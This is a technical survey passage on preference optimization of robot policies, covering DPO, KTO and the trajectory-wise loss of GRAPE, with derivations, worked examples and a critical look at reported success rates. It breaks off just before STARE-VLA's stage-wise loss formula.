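# Preference optimization of vision-language-action and diffusion robot policies, 2024–2026

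## Pretrained robot policies and the idea of learning from comparisons

A robot policy is a function that takes in what a robot senses and returns what it should do next. Engineers used to train most policies from scratch, often one per task. The large policies of the last few years start from a neural network already trained on images and text from the internet, then learn to act from recordings of people steering robots. After this training, researchers can apply preference optimization. They take a better and a worse behaviour, such as a grasp that held and a grasp that slipped, and adjust the policy so that the better one becomes more probable relative to the worse. The technique comes from work on language models, and how well its mathematics fits a robot depends largely on the form of the policy's output.

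### What the policies take in and put out

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as one that generates actions from visual and linguistic inputs and is built on at least one large vision or language model. This definition includes systems that write a plan in words for a separate controller to carry out, but the policies discussed here output motor commands directly.

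*OpenVLA* (2024) presents an openly released model of the same name, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. At each step, the model takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". It outputs seven numbers that encode a small change in the position and rotation of the robot's hand and a command to the gripper. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a model, also called π0, that takes two or three images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It outputs the next 50 actions at once. A short sequence of future actions like this is called an action chunk. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, this chunk covers one second of movement.

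OpenVLA produces its seven numbers the way a language model produces words. For each dimension, its developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, so an action becomes seven bin numbers. If a dimension ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, one bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The developers overwrote the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with the 256 bin numbers and trained the network on ordinary next-token prediction. The probability of an action is then the product of seven conditional probabilities, which the network computes exactly.

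Generating actions one token at a time is slow. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that with one token per dimension per time step, a chunk of T actions in D dimensions takes T × D tokens. A chunk of 50 seven-dimensional actions would therefore take 350 tokens, generated one after another. OpenVLA predicts single actions and runs at about six per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Newer tokenizers such as FAST compress a whole chunk before dividing it into tokens. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the FAST version of π0 matches the original with less training compute.

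Diffusion policies, the other family, do not use tokens. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the policy starts from random noise in the shape of an action sequence. A network estimates the noise, the policy subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats until a clean sequence remains. Training adds a known amount of noise to a demonstrated sequence and penalizes the squared error of the network's estimate of that noise. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only ten steps at run time, which took about a tenth of a second. Their policy executes only part of each predicted sequence before taking a new observation and predicting again.

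A diffusion policy can represent several good answers at once. In one test, a robot must push a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. A network that predicts the average of the demonstrations would aim for the middle, into the block. The diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each attempt.

A flow-matching policy works on the same principle with a simpler path from noise to action. In the convention of *Hermite Curves*, for an action chunk $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, one mixes the two and trains a network $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from action to noise, given the robot's observation:

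$$a_t = t\,\epsilon + (1-t)\,a, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t) - (\epsilon - a)\rVert^2 .$$

At run time the policy starts at $t=1$, pure noise, and follows the learned direction backwards to $t=0$. π0 takes ten such steps. (Black and colleagues run the clock the other way, which calls for the target $a-\epsilon$. Their paper prints it with the sign reversed.)

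*ActionCache* (2026) observes that flow matching has become common in recent VLAs. The line between the families has blurred, however. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a four-billion-parameter backbone learns from FAST tokens, while a smaller "action expert" learns by flow matching and produces the movements. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) takes a third approach with OpenVLA-OFT, replacing OpenVLA's tokens with a small network that outputs real numbers. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) classes this as direct regression. Such a policy outputs a single action and defines no distribution over actions unless one assumes some noise around that output.

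Preference training relies on the probability of a policy's actions, which is exact and easy to compute for a token policy but takes a lot of computation for a flow-matching policy. Ai and colleagues note that the flow-matching training loss corresponds only to an approximate lower bound on the log-likelihood. Methods for flow-matching policies therefore use a surrogate likelihood computed from the denoising error.

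Researchers judge all of these policies by their success rate, which is the share of rollouts (attempts at a task from start to finish) that reach the goal. Three simulated test beds recur in the preference literature. LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 tasks with language instructions and supplies 50 human demonstrations per task. Its four suites vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goal or all of these together. SimplerEnv recreates real robot set-ups in simulation, so researchers can test policies trained on real-robot data without the robot. RoboMimic (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2021) has a smaller set of arm-manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, and researchers often use it to test diffusion policies.

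### Where imitation falls short

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained policy further on demonstrations of the tasks at hand. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that sees observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and has instruction $q$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q).$$

Minimizing this loss makes each recorded action more probable in the situation where the demonstrator took it. Diffusion and flow-matching policies use their denoising error instead of the log-probability. A fairly small amount of data can be enough. OpenVLA's developers adapted the model to new robot set-ups with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task.

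The weakness of this loss is that it tests the policy only in situations the demonstrator encountered. When the robot acts by itself, a small error puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound, which is that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps of its own. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

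Imitation learning has a worse worst case when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error that grows exponentially with task length, relative to its error on the expert's data. The result holds even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself, and it applies to any algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

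Mathematicians constructed these systems to be hard, so the theorem does not predict how a particular kitchen robot will perform. It does help explain some common practices in the field. In simulations on one of the hard systems, plain regression drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the theorem as a reason to change how the robot executes actions and how people collect data, since a different learning procedure will not help. The theorem does not cover preference training on the policy's own rollouts, because those rollouts are new data from the environment. Such training might therefore avoid the problem, but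 there is no guarantee that it will.

Black and colleagues also point out that good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes.

SFT also wastes data from failed attempts. If a policy attempts a task twenty times and succeeds eight times, SFT can copy the eight successes but must discard the twelve failures, since copying them would teach the robot to fail. This problem is one starting point for *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a method for comparing whole trajectories. *GRAPE* adds that demonstrators pursue different aims, such as safety or efficiency, which are not stated in the recordings and which SFT copies indiscriminately.

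Policies can also learn from failures without comparisons. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed episodes as well as good ones, adding labels to the prompt that gave a quality score from 1 to 5, the length of the episode, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. At run time they prompt for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. This is still imitation, and it needs no reference policy or preference pairs. The policy can still produce bad behaviour under a different prompt, whereas a preference loss directly lowers the probability of that behaviour.

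### From a comparison to a training loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of behaviours without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Below, $x$ is the policy's input, such as an image and an instruction, and $a$ is a behaviour. Each preference pair contains a better behaviour $a_w$ (chosen) and a worse one $a_l$ (rejected).

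The derivation begins with a model of the person who compares. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every behaviour has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and that the chance of preferring one behaviour depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a_w)}}{e^{r(x,a_w)} + e^{r(x,a_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

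Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives a 73% preference and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Next comes the goal of training. The policy should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,a)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

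The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. The older method fits a reward network to the comparisons and then maximizes this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues skipped that stage because the objective has an exact solution. Define

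$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each behaviour reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

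As it stands the formula is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible behaviour. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, a scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both behaviours, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of π* and asking it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

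$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen behaviour and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger the more wrongly the implicit reward ranks the pair, so pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue on language models of up to six billion parameters.

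The cancellation requires both behaviours to respond to the same $x$. This is easy to meet with text, because a language model can respond to one prompt twice. With a robot, someone has to put the objects back where they were, and after the first differing action the policy no longer receives the same images in both attempts.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot can grasp a mug by the handle or by the rim, and the reference policy chooses the handle with probability 0.4 and the rim with probability 0.6. The hidden reward is 1 for the handle and 0 for the rim, and β = 1. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model then prefers the handle in 73% of comparisons.

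The normalizer is Z = 0.4 × e¹ + 0.6 × e⁰ ≈ 1.687. The best policy takes the handle with probability 1.087/1.687 ≈ 0.644 and the rim with probability 0.356. The implicit rewards are log(0.644/0.4) ≈ 0.477 and log(0.356/0.6) ≈ −0.523. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z ≈ 0.523, so their difference is still 1.

| | Handle | Rim | DPO loss if the handle is always the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
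| Reference policy | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Best policy for these rewards | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.313 |
| Further training | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

The last column shows that the loss does not always provide a stopping point. If the data reflect the judge's real hesitation, with the handle winning 73% of the time, the average loss reaches its minimum at 0.644 and training stops there. But a data set often records each comparison only once, with one winner, and the loss then keeps falling as the handle's probability climbs toward 1. The best policy also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the same reward gap of 1 gives the best policy a 0.9999 probability of choosing the handle.

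With only two actions, raising the probability of one must lower the probability of the other. But a real policy has a vast number of possible actions, and the loss constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the two being compared. If the chosen action becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the loss decreases, even though the probability taken from both has moved to actions that nobody compared.

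### Good and bad labels without pairs

Robots produce success and failure labels more naturally than matched pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), can use such data because it needs only a mark of good or bad on each behaviour. KTO takes the same log-ratio as DPO, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compares it with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. A good example contributes the loss $\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))]$ and a bad one $\lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))]$, where the two weights can offset an imbalance between successes and failures. The loss flattens at both extremes, so very easy or very hard examples barely change the policy. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also prevent the policy from learning hard cases that it needs.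 In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter model it still did so after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Those experiments were all on text, where computing $r_\theta$ is straightforward. A flow-matching robot policy needs a surrogate for $r_\theta$, as it does under DPO.

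## Comparing whole trajectories

DPO compares two responses to the same input, but two robot rollouts stop sharing inputs as soon as their actions differ. *GRAPE* (Zhang et al., November 2024, revised February 2025) therefore treats an entire rollout as one response. The shared input is then only the instruction and the starting situation, and everything after that, including later camera images, is part of the response. This method, called trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), needs one label per pair of rollouts, which is far easier to get than a label for each of the hundred or so actions inside them.

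### From trajectory probabilities to a sum over steps

Write $\zeta = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T)$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps under instruction $q$. For a chosen trajectory $\zeta_w$ and a rejected one $\zeta_l$, the TPO loss is the DPO loss with trajectories in place of single responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta_l\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l\mid q)}\right)\right)\right].$$

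The probability of a trajectory looks impossible to compute, because it depends on the world as well as on the policy. When a gripper closes on a mug, the next image differs according to whether the mug holds or slips, and nobody has a formula for those chances. Given the first observation, the full probability is

$$P_\pi(\zeta\mid o_1,q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid o_t,q)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_t,a_t).$$

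But the loss needs only the ratio of this quantity under two policies. Both act in the same world, so the second product is identical in the numerator and the denominator and divides out. What remains is a sum over steps:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\zeta\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta\mid q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid o_t,q)}.$$

Zhang and colleagues reach this formula by a shortcut. They start by writing the trajectory's probability as the product of the action probabilities. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) carries out the cancellation explicitly for language models that run code while solving math problems.

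Training needs no simulator once the rollouts exist. The program feeds the recorded images to the trained policy and the frozen reference, computes the log-probability each assigns to the recorded action, and adds up the differences. OpenVLA uses seven tokens per action, so a 100-step rollout gives 700 token log-ratios. The code that Zhang and colleagues released handles one pair of trajectories at a time on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They mention that the method could be adapted to diffusion policies, but their experiments train OpenVLA, whose action probabilities can be computed exactly.

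### What has to cancel

The dynamics always cancel in the log-ratio, but whether minimizing the loss leads to the best policy depends on the normalizer.

*GRAPE* gives the reward of a trajectory as $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(\zeta)$, which makes $Z$ a function of the trajectory. The $Z$ terms for the two different trajectories in a pair would then not cancel, and the loss would not follow. In the original derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The argument in *GRAPE* works if the term is instead $Z(o_1,q)$, a sum over all the trajectories that could follow from the start $o_1$ under the instruction $q$. The printed version is probably a notation error, since Zhang and colleagues require both trajectories to begin in the same state.

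A derivation that goes step by step makes the assumptions easier to see. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked one out for generated text. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state $s$, meaning the most reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can expect from there onward. If every action leads to exactly one next state, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

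The best policy makes an action more probable than the reference does if the immediate reward and the change in prospects add up to something positive. Summing over the trajectory, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last step is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_1).$$

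Here $V(s_1)$ takes the place of $\beta\log Z$. It cancels when we compare two trajectories that start from the same state, even if their lengths differ.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object that the normalizer depends on the current state and so cannot cancel over several turns. This is correct when each step is a separate DPO problem, because the two rollouts pass through different states. But in the sum above, the intermediate terms cancel within each trajectory, so the objection does not apply when the outcome of every action is certain.

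Differences in the start state, however, can bias the comparison. Suppose the mug is right in front of the gripper in one rollout and behind a kettle in the other, with start-state values of 0.8 and 0.3. Even if the robot does as well as possible in both, the easy rollout earns about 0.5 more reward on average. A loss without the $V(s_1)$ term attributes that gap to the actions. It therefore raises the probability of the actions taken in the easy arrangement and lowers the probability of those taken in the hard one, which may have been just as good.

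The data format in the released *GRAPE* code guards against this by pairing each chosen trajectory with a rejected one from the same task and a consistent initial state. A simulator can restore a scene exactly, but on a real table the match is only approximate. Unpaired rollouts are harder to use. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that without pairs the normalizer does not cancel and has to be learned separately.

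### When the outcome is partly luck

Adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text, so it is safe to assume certain outcomes in text generation. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the argument to software engineering, where running the same command on the same files gives the same output. The trained and reference policies both give zero probability to any trajectory that the environment rules out, and the formula for the best policy keeps the same form. The assumption fits robots less well, because friction, a slightly loose gripper or the weight of a closed carton can change the outcome without being visible in any image.

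When outcomes are random, the formula can describe a distribution that no policy can produce. In an extreme case, a wet mug slips from the gripper half the time, whatever the robot does. The reward is 1 if the grip holds and 0 if the mug slips. Reweighting the reference trajectories by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives a distribution in which the grip holds 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1, but no choice of actions can raise the actual rate above 50%.

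Xiong and colleagues worked out the size of the error. In their analysis, random dynamics add a third term to the reward equation:

$$r(\zeta) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big[V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The last sum measures luck, or how much better each new state is than expected given the action. In the mug example, the value before the grasp is 0.5, so the luck term is +0.5 when the grasp holds and −0.5 when the mug slips, which accounts for the whole difference in reward. The correct log-ratios are all zero because the choice of action doesn't change the expected reward, so the reference policy is already as good as any other.

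TPO leaves out the luck term. One rollout in the pair still counts as the winner, so training still changes the policy. If both rollouts contain the same grasp from the same image, the two updates to that action's probability cancel. The movements after the slip have no counterpart in the other rollout, so training makes them less probable even if they were a sensible attempt to pick the mug up again. Training on more pairs would not average out this effect, because a rollout with a slip loses nearly every comparison with one where the grasp held.

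According to Xiong and colleagues, the luck term is, with probability at least 0.9, no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual steps, so the error is small when each step is almost predictable. They conclude that the loss is valid only for deterministic transitions and biased otherwise. They propose training a network to estimate $V$, computing the luck term by sampling, and adding it to the loss as a margin, but they leave this for future work. They admit that it blurs the line between preference optimization and ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a large part of what people hoped to avoid by using DPO.

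Shi and colleagues tried another way out. They replaced the KL penalty on the policy's actions with a penalty on how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. The normalizer then becomes a single constant, but it enters once per step, so two trajectories of unequal length leave a remainder. Dividing by a factor that depends on length removes it. The resulting loss multiplies the log-ratio at step $t$, counted from zero, by

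$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

which gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the eleventh step counts about 35% as much as the first. That seems awkward for a robot whose decisive grasp comes halfway through. Shi and colleagues also concede that in dynamic multi-turn environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective", and they offer theirs as a good approximation.

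For *GRAPE* the bias probably matters less in simulation than on a real arm, because a simulator that starts from the same state and receives the same commands usually returns nearly the same result. Even with a perfect simulator, though, the derivations for text would not fully carry over, because they assume a state that contains everything written so far. OpenVLA acts on the current image, so it cannot tell whether the robot knocked into a glass ten seconds ago, although a score for the whole trajectory may depend on that collision. Zhang and colleagues assume that the current observation is enough, and note that their method could also work with policies that take in past images.

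### A worked example

Suppose both rollouts last 100 steps. After some training, the log-ratio is +0.02 at every step of the chosen rollout and −0.01 at every step of the rejected one, and β = 0.1. Each chosen action has become about 2% more probable than under the reference policy, a change too small to notice at any single step. The sums are +2 and −1. The chosen trajectory as a whole is now about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin is

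$$0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big) = 0.3,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.554$, down from 0.693 at the start of training. In terms of the Bradley-Terry model, the policy now implies a 57% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen rollout.

The sum also depends on the rollout's length. A robot that succeeds can stop, whereas one that fails often keeps trying until time runs out, so rejected rollouts tend to be longer. If the chosen rollout had taken only 50 steps, its sum would be +1 and the margin would fall to 0.2, even though the per-step values would be the same. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites, avoids this by using the average log-probability per turn. In the example, averaging would shrink the margin from 0.3 to 0.003, so β would have to be about a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

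### Which step deserves the credit

The loss depends on the two sums and on nothing else about the steps. Suppose the grasp at step 40 decided whether the chosen rollout succeeded. The same total of +2 can arise in very different ways:

| Change in the chosen rollout | Log-ratio at the grasp | Total over the other 99 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | +0.02 | +1.98 | 0.554 |
| All at the grasp | +2 | 0 | 0.554 |
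| Everywhere except the grasp | −1 | +3 | 0.554 |

In the last row, the policy has become less likely to make the grasp that led to its trajectory being preferred, yet the loss is no higher. This is an example of what reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions in a long sequence caused the result.

The gradient has the same limitation. At a margin of 0.3, training raises the log-probability of every action in the chosen rollout and lowers that of every action in the rejected rollout, all with the same weight of about 0.043. If the robot reached for the mug perfectly, lifted it and then dropped it in the rejected rollout, training lowers the log-probability of the reaching movement with the same weight as the drop.

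The method can still work because the upward and downward pushes on action probabilities partly cancel. When a successful and a failed rollout begin with nearly the same reaching movement, both pushes apply to nearly the same action in nearly the same image, so the remaining effect is concentrated where the rollouts differ. Some of those differences are accidental, such as the arm drifting slightly left in the successful rollout. The method needs enough pairs for these to average out before it can isolate the real cause of success or failure.

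Language models provide some evidence that this happens. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for text, per-token log-ratios can represent any reward that varies from token to token, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of whole summaries and gave it two summaries of a post about a job offer, one correct and one with the wrong salary and job level. The log-ratios changed mainly at the errors. This result is encouraging but qualitative, and it rests on a few examples. The proof shows only that correct credit assignment is possible, and Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true one. The real-robot preference data in *GRAPE* consist of 30 trajectories.

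*STARE-VLA* (2025) criticizes TPO for leaving it unclear which stage of a task produced the preference, and adds that dividing attempts into successes and failures ignores differences among those that partly succeed. *PAPO-VLA* (2026) addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning, where one reward for a whole trajectory gives little information about its individual actions. It gives more importance to actions that it identifies as planning.

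*RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes diffusion policies, turns trajectory labels into step labels by explicitly assuming that each step in the preferred trajectory is likely better than the step at the same time in the other. This assumption is easy to apply but often wrong about individual steps. A robot that fumbles its first grasp, recovers and finishes the task will be preferred to one that grasps cleanly and then drops the object, even though its early steps were worse. The two arms may also be in different places by step 30, so their next movements can't be meaningfully compared.

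### GRAPE's training loop

Zhang and colleagues begin with an OpenVLA model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Their procedure then repeats the same cycle:

1. The current policy attempts each task several times.
2. A program scores every rollout, using task success, the policy's own log-probability and automatically written cost functions, and ranks the rollouts within each task.
3. It pairs each of the top $m$ with each of the bottom $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs per task.
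4. The policy trains on these pairs with the TPO loss, and the updated policy collects the next round of rollouts.

The experiments used five rollouts per task and paired the best with the worst, giving one pair per task in each round. The real-robot experiments collected 75 rollouts across 15 tasks and kept 30 of them. The SimplerEnv preference data set has 80 trajectories. Each round of training made one pass through the data and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged.

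*GRAPE* ranks rollouts by a continuous score, so it can produce a preference pair even when every attempt at a task fails. A method that needs a success for each pair would get no training data from such a task. The fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeds in about 30% of SimplerEnv attempts, so if every task were equally hard, all five attempts would fail on about 17% of tasks. The rollout *GRAPE* chooses may then be a failure that was less bad than the others, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat it.

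Collecting fresh rollouts in each round keeps the comparisons relevant to what the policy currently does. Zhang and colleagues borrow this from reinforcement learning, where training on the policy's own recent behaviour often gives better results than training on old data. Training in rounds also requires choosing a reference policy after the first round. A reference fixed at the original policy limits the total change, while one replaced after each round limits only the change per round, so the policy can move much further over time. Xiong and colleagues compared these options for their mathematics agents and found that replacing the reference worked better on the kind of problem the model had trained on. They also cite earlier work in which constraining the policy more strongly to stay near the original reduced forgetting on other tasks. In *GRAPE* the reference is the fine-tuned policy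 from before preference training, and the published algorithm has no step that replaces it. *When and What to Teach* resets the reference at every update.

### Success rates

The revised version of *GRAPE* compares three versions of OpenVLA. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other two were then trained further, one using DPO with preferences defined at each step and the other using TPO. The supervised fine-tuning used only 320 demonstrations on a Franka arm for the real tasks and 100 simulated trajectories, generated by another robot policy called Octo, for SimplerEnv. For LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues started from models that OpenVLA's developers had already fine-tuned.

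| Average success rate | Supervised fine-tuning | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 29.5% | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| LIBERO | 74.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| Real robot, 300 trials each | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

*GRAPE* gained 13.6 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning in SimplerEnv, 5.5 in LIBERO and 18 on the real robot. (The paper's headline numbers look much larger because they are relative changes.) The real-robot test covered 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the objects started in the same positions for every model. Assuming independent trials, the 11-point lead over step-wise DPO has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19 points, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for single categories, such as the four familiar real-world tasks, where *GRAPE* succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts and step-wise DPO in 20.

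The simulated gains vary considerably by task. In SimplerEnv, success at stacking a green cube on a yellow one doubled from 20% to 40%, while success at putting a Coke can on a towel fell from 38% to 32%, a difference of only three rollouts if each task had 50 attempts, as the rounding suggests. Average success rose in every test category: from 28% to 43% on familiar tasks, from 32.7% to 40.7% with unseen objects, from 29.5% to 41.8% with changed sizes and shapes, and from 28% to 47% with reworded instructions. In LIBERO, the suite of long tasks remained the hardest, though success rose from 51.8% to 57.2%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

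The SimplerEnv results also include how often the robot grasped the object, which gives a rough idea of where in the task the policy improved. The grasp rate rose from 51.4% to 67.3%. Among attempts with a successful grasp, the share that completed the task rose from about 57% to 64%, so most of the gain came from better grasping. This fits the view that whole-trajectory labels can improve particular skills without step-level labels, but it does not show that training credited the right actions.

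TPO's lead over step-wise DPO is weaker evidence for comparing whole trajectories than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues kept the TPO loss but paired random successes with random failures instead of using their ranking, average success in SimplerEnv was 34.6%, compared with 33.7% for step-wise DPO. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how they chose the pairs, and little from the trajectory loss itself. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only to imitate the best new rollouts, so it cannot show how much the policy gained by learning from failures and how much by seeing more good examples.

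Repeating the loop brought little further improvement. The first round raised the success rate in SimplerEnv by 13.6 percentage points to 43.1%, the second raised it to 44.8%, and the third to 44.9%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as convergence. But the policy was still failing more than half the time, and at that success rate five attempts at a task would nearly always include both successes and failures, so the loop still had trajectories to compare. The small number of pairs or the constraint of staying close to a fixed reference policy could each explain the plateau, but the experiment varied neither.

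## Comparing stages and single actions

TPO gives a whole rollout one label, so if the robot reaches correctly but then drops the object, training makes both the reach and the drop less likely. Comparing smaller parts of a rollout can focus training on the part that went wrong. *STARE-VLA*, from December 2025, compares the stages of a task, such as reaching and grasping. Action Preference Optimization (APO), also from 2025, marks individual actions as good or bad. Both need more labels than TPO, and labels for smaller parts are harder to verify.

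### Dividing a rollout into stages

*STARE-VLA* splits a pick-and-place task into four stages: reach, grasp, transport and place. A program finds the boundaries with geometric rules. Reaching ends when the hand touches the object, and grasping ends when the object rises above a small height. Transport ends when the object comes within a set distance of the goal. Placing ends when the robot has let go and the object stays put. Other tasks have different stages, such as reach, grasp, lift and upright for standing a peg on its end.

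These rules need the positions of the hand and the object. All the experiments in the paper ran in simulation, where those positions are known exactly. On a real arm, a vision system would have to estimate them, and its errors would shift the boundaries. Someone also has to write the rules for each kind of task. *Temporal GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, automates part of this work. It generates an ordered list of stages from the instruction and the first camera image, then turns each stage into a condition that a program can detect.

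### A separate comparison for each stage

Let $m_k(\zeta)$ be the average log-ratio between the trained and the reference policy over the steps of stage $k$, and let $c_k(\zeta)$ be a cost that measures how badly the robot carried out that stage. With $K$ stages, the loss is

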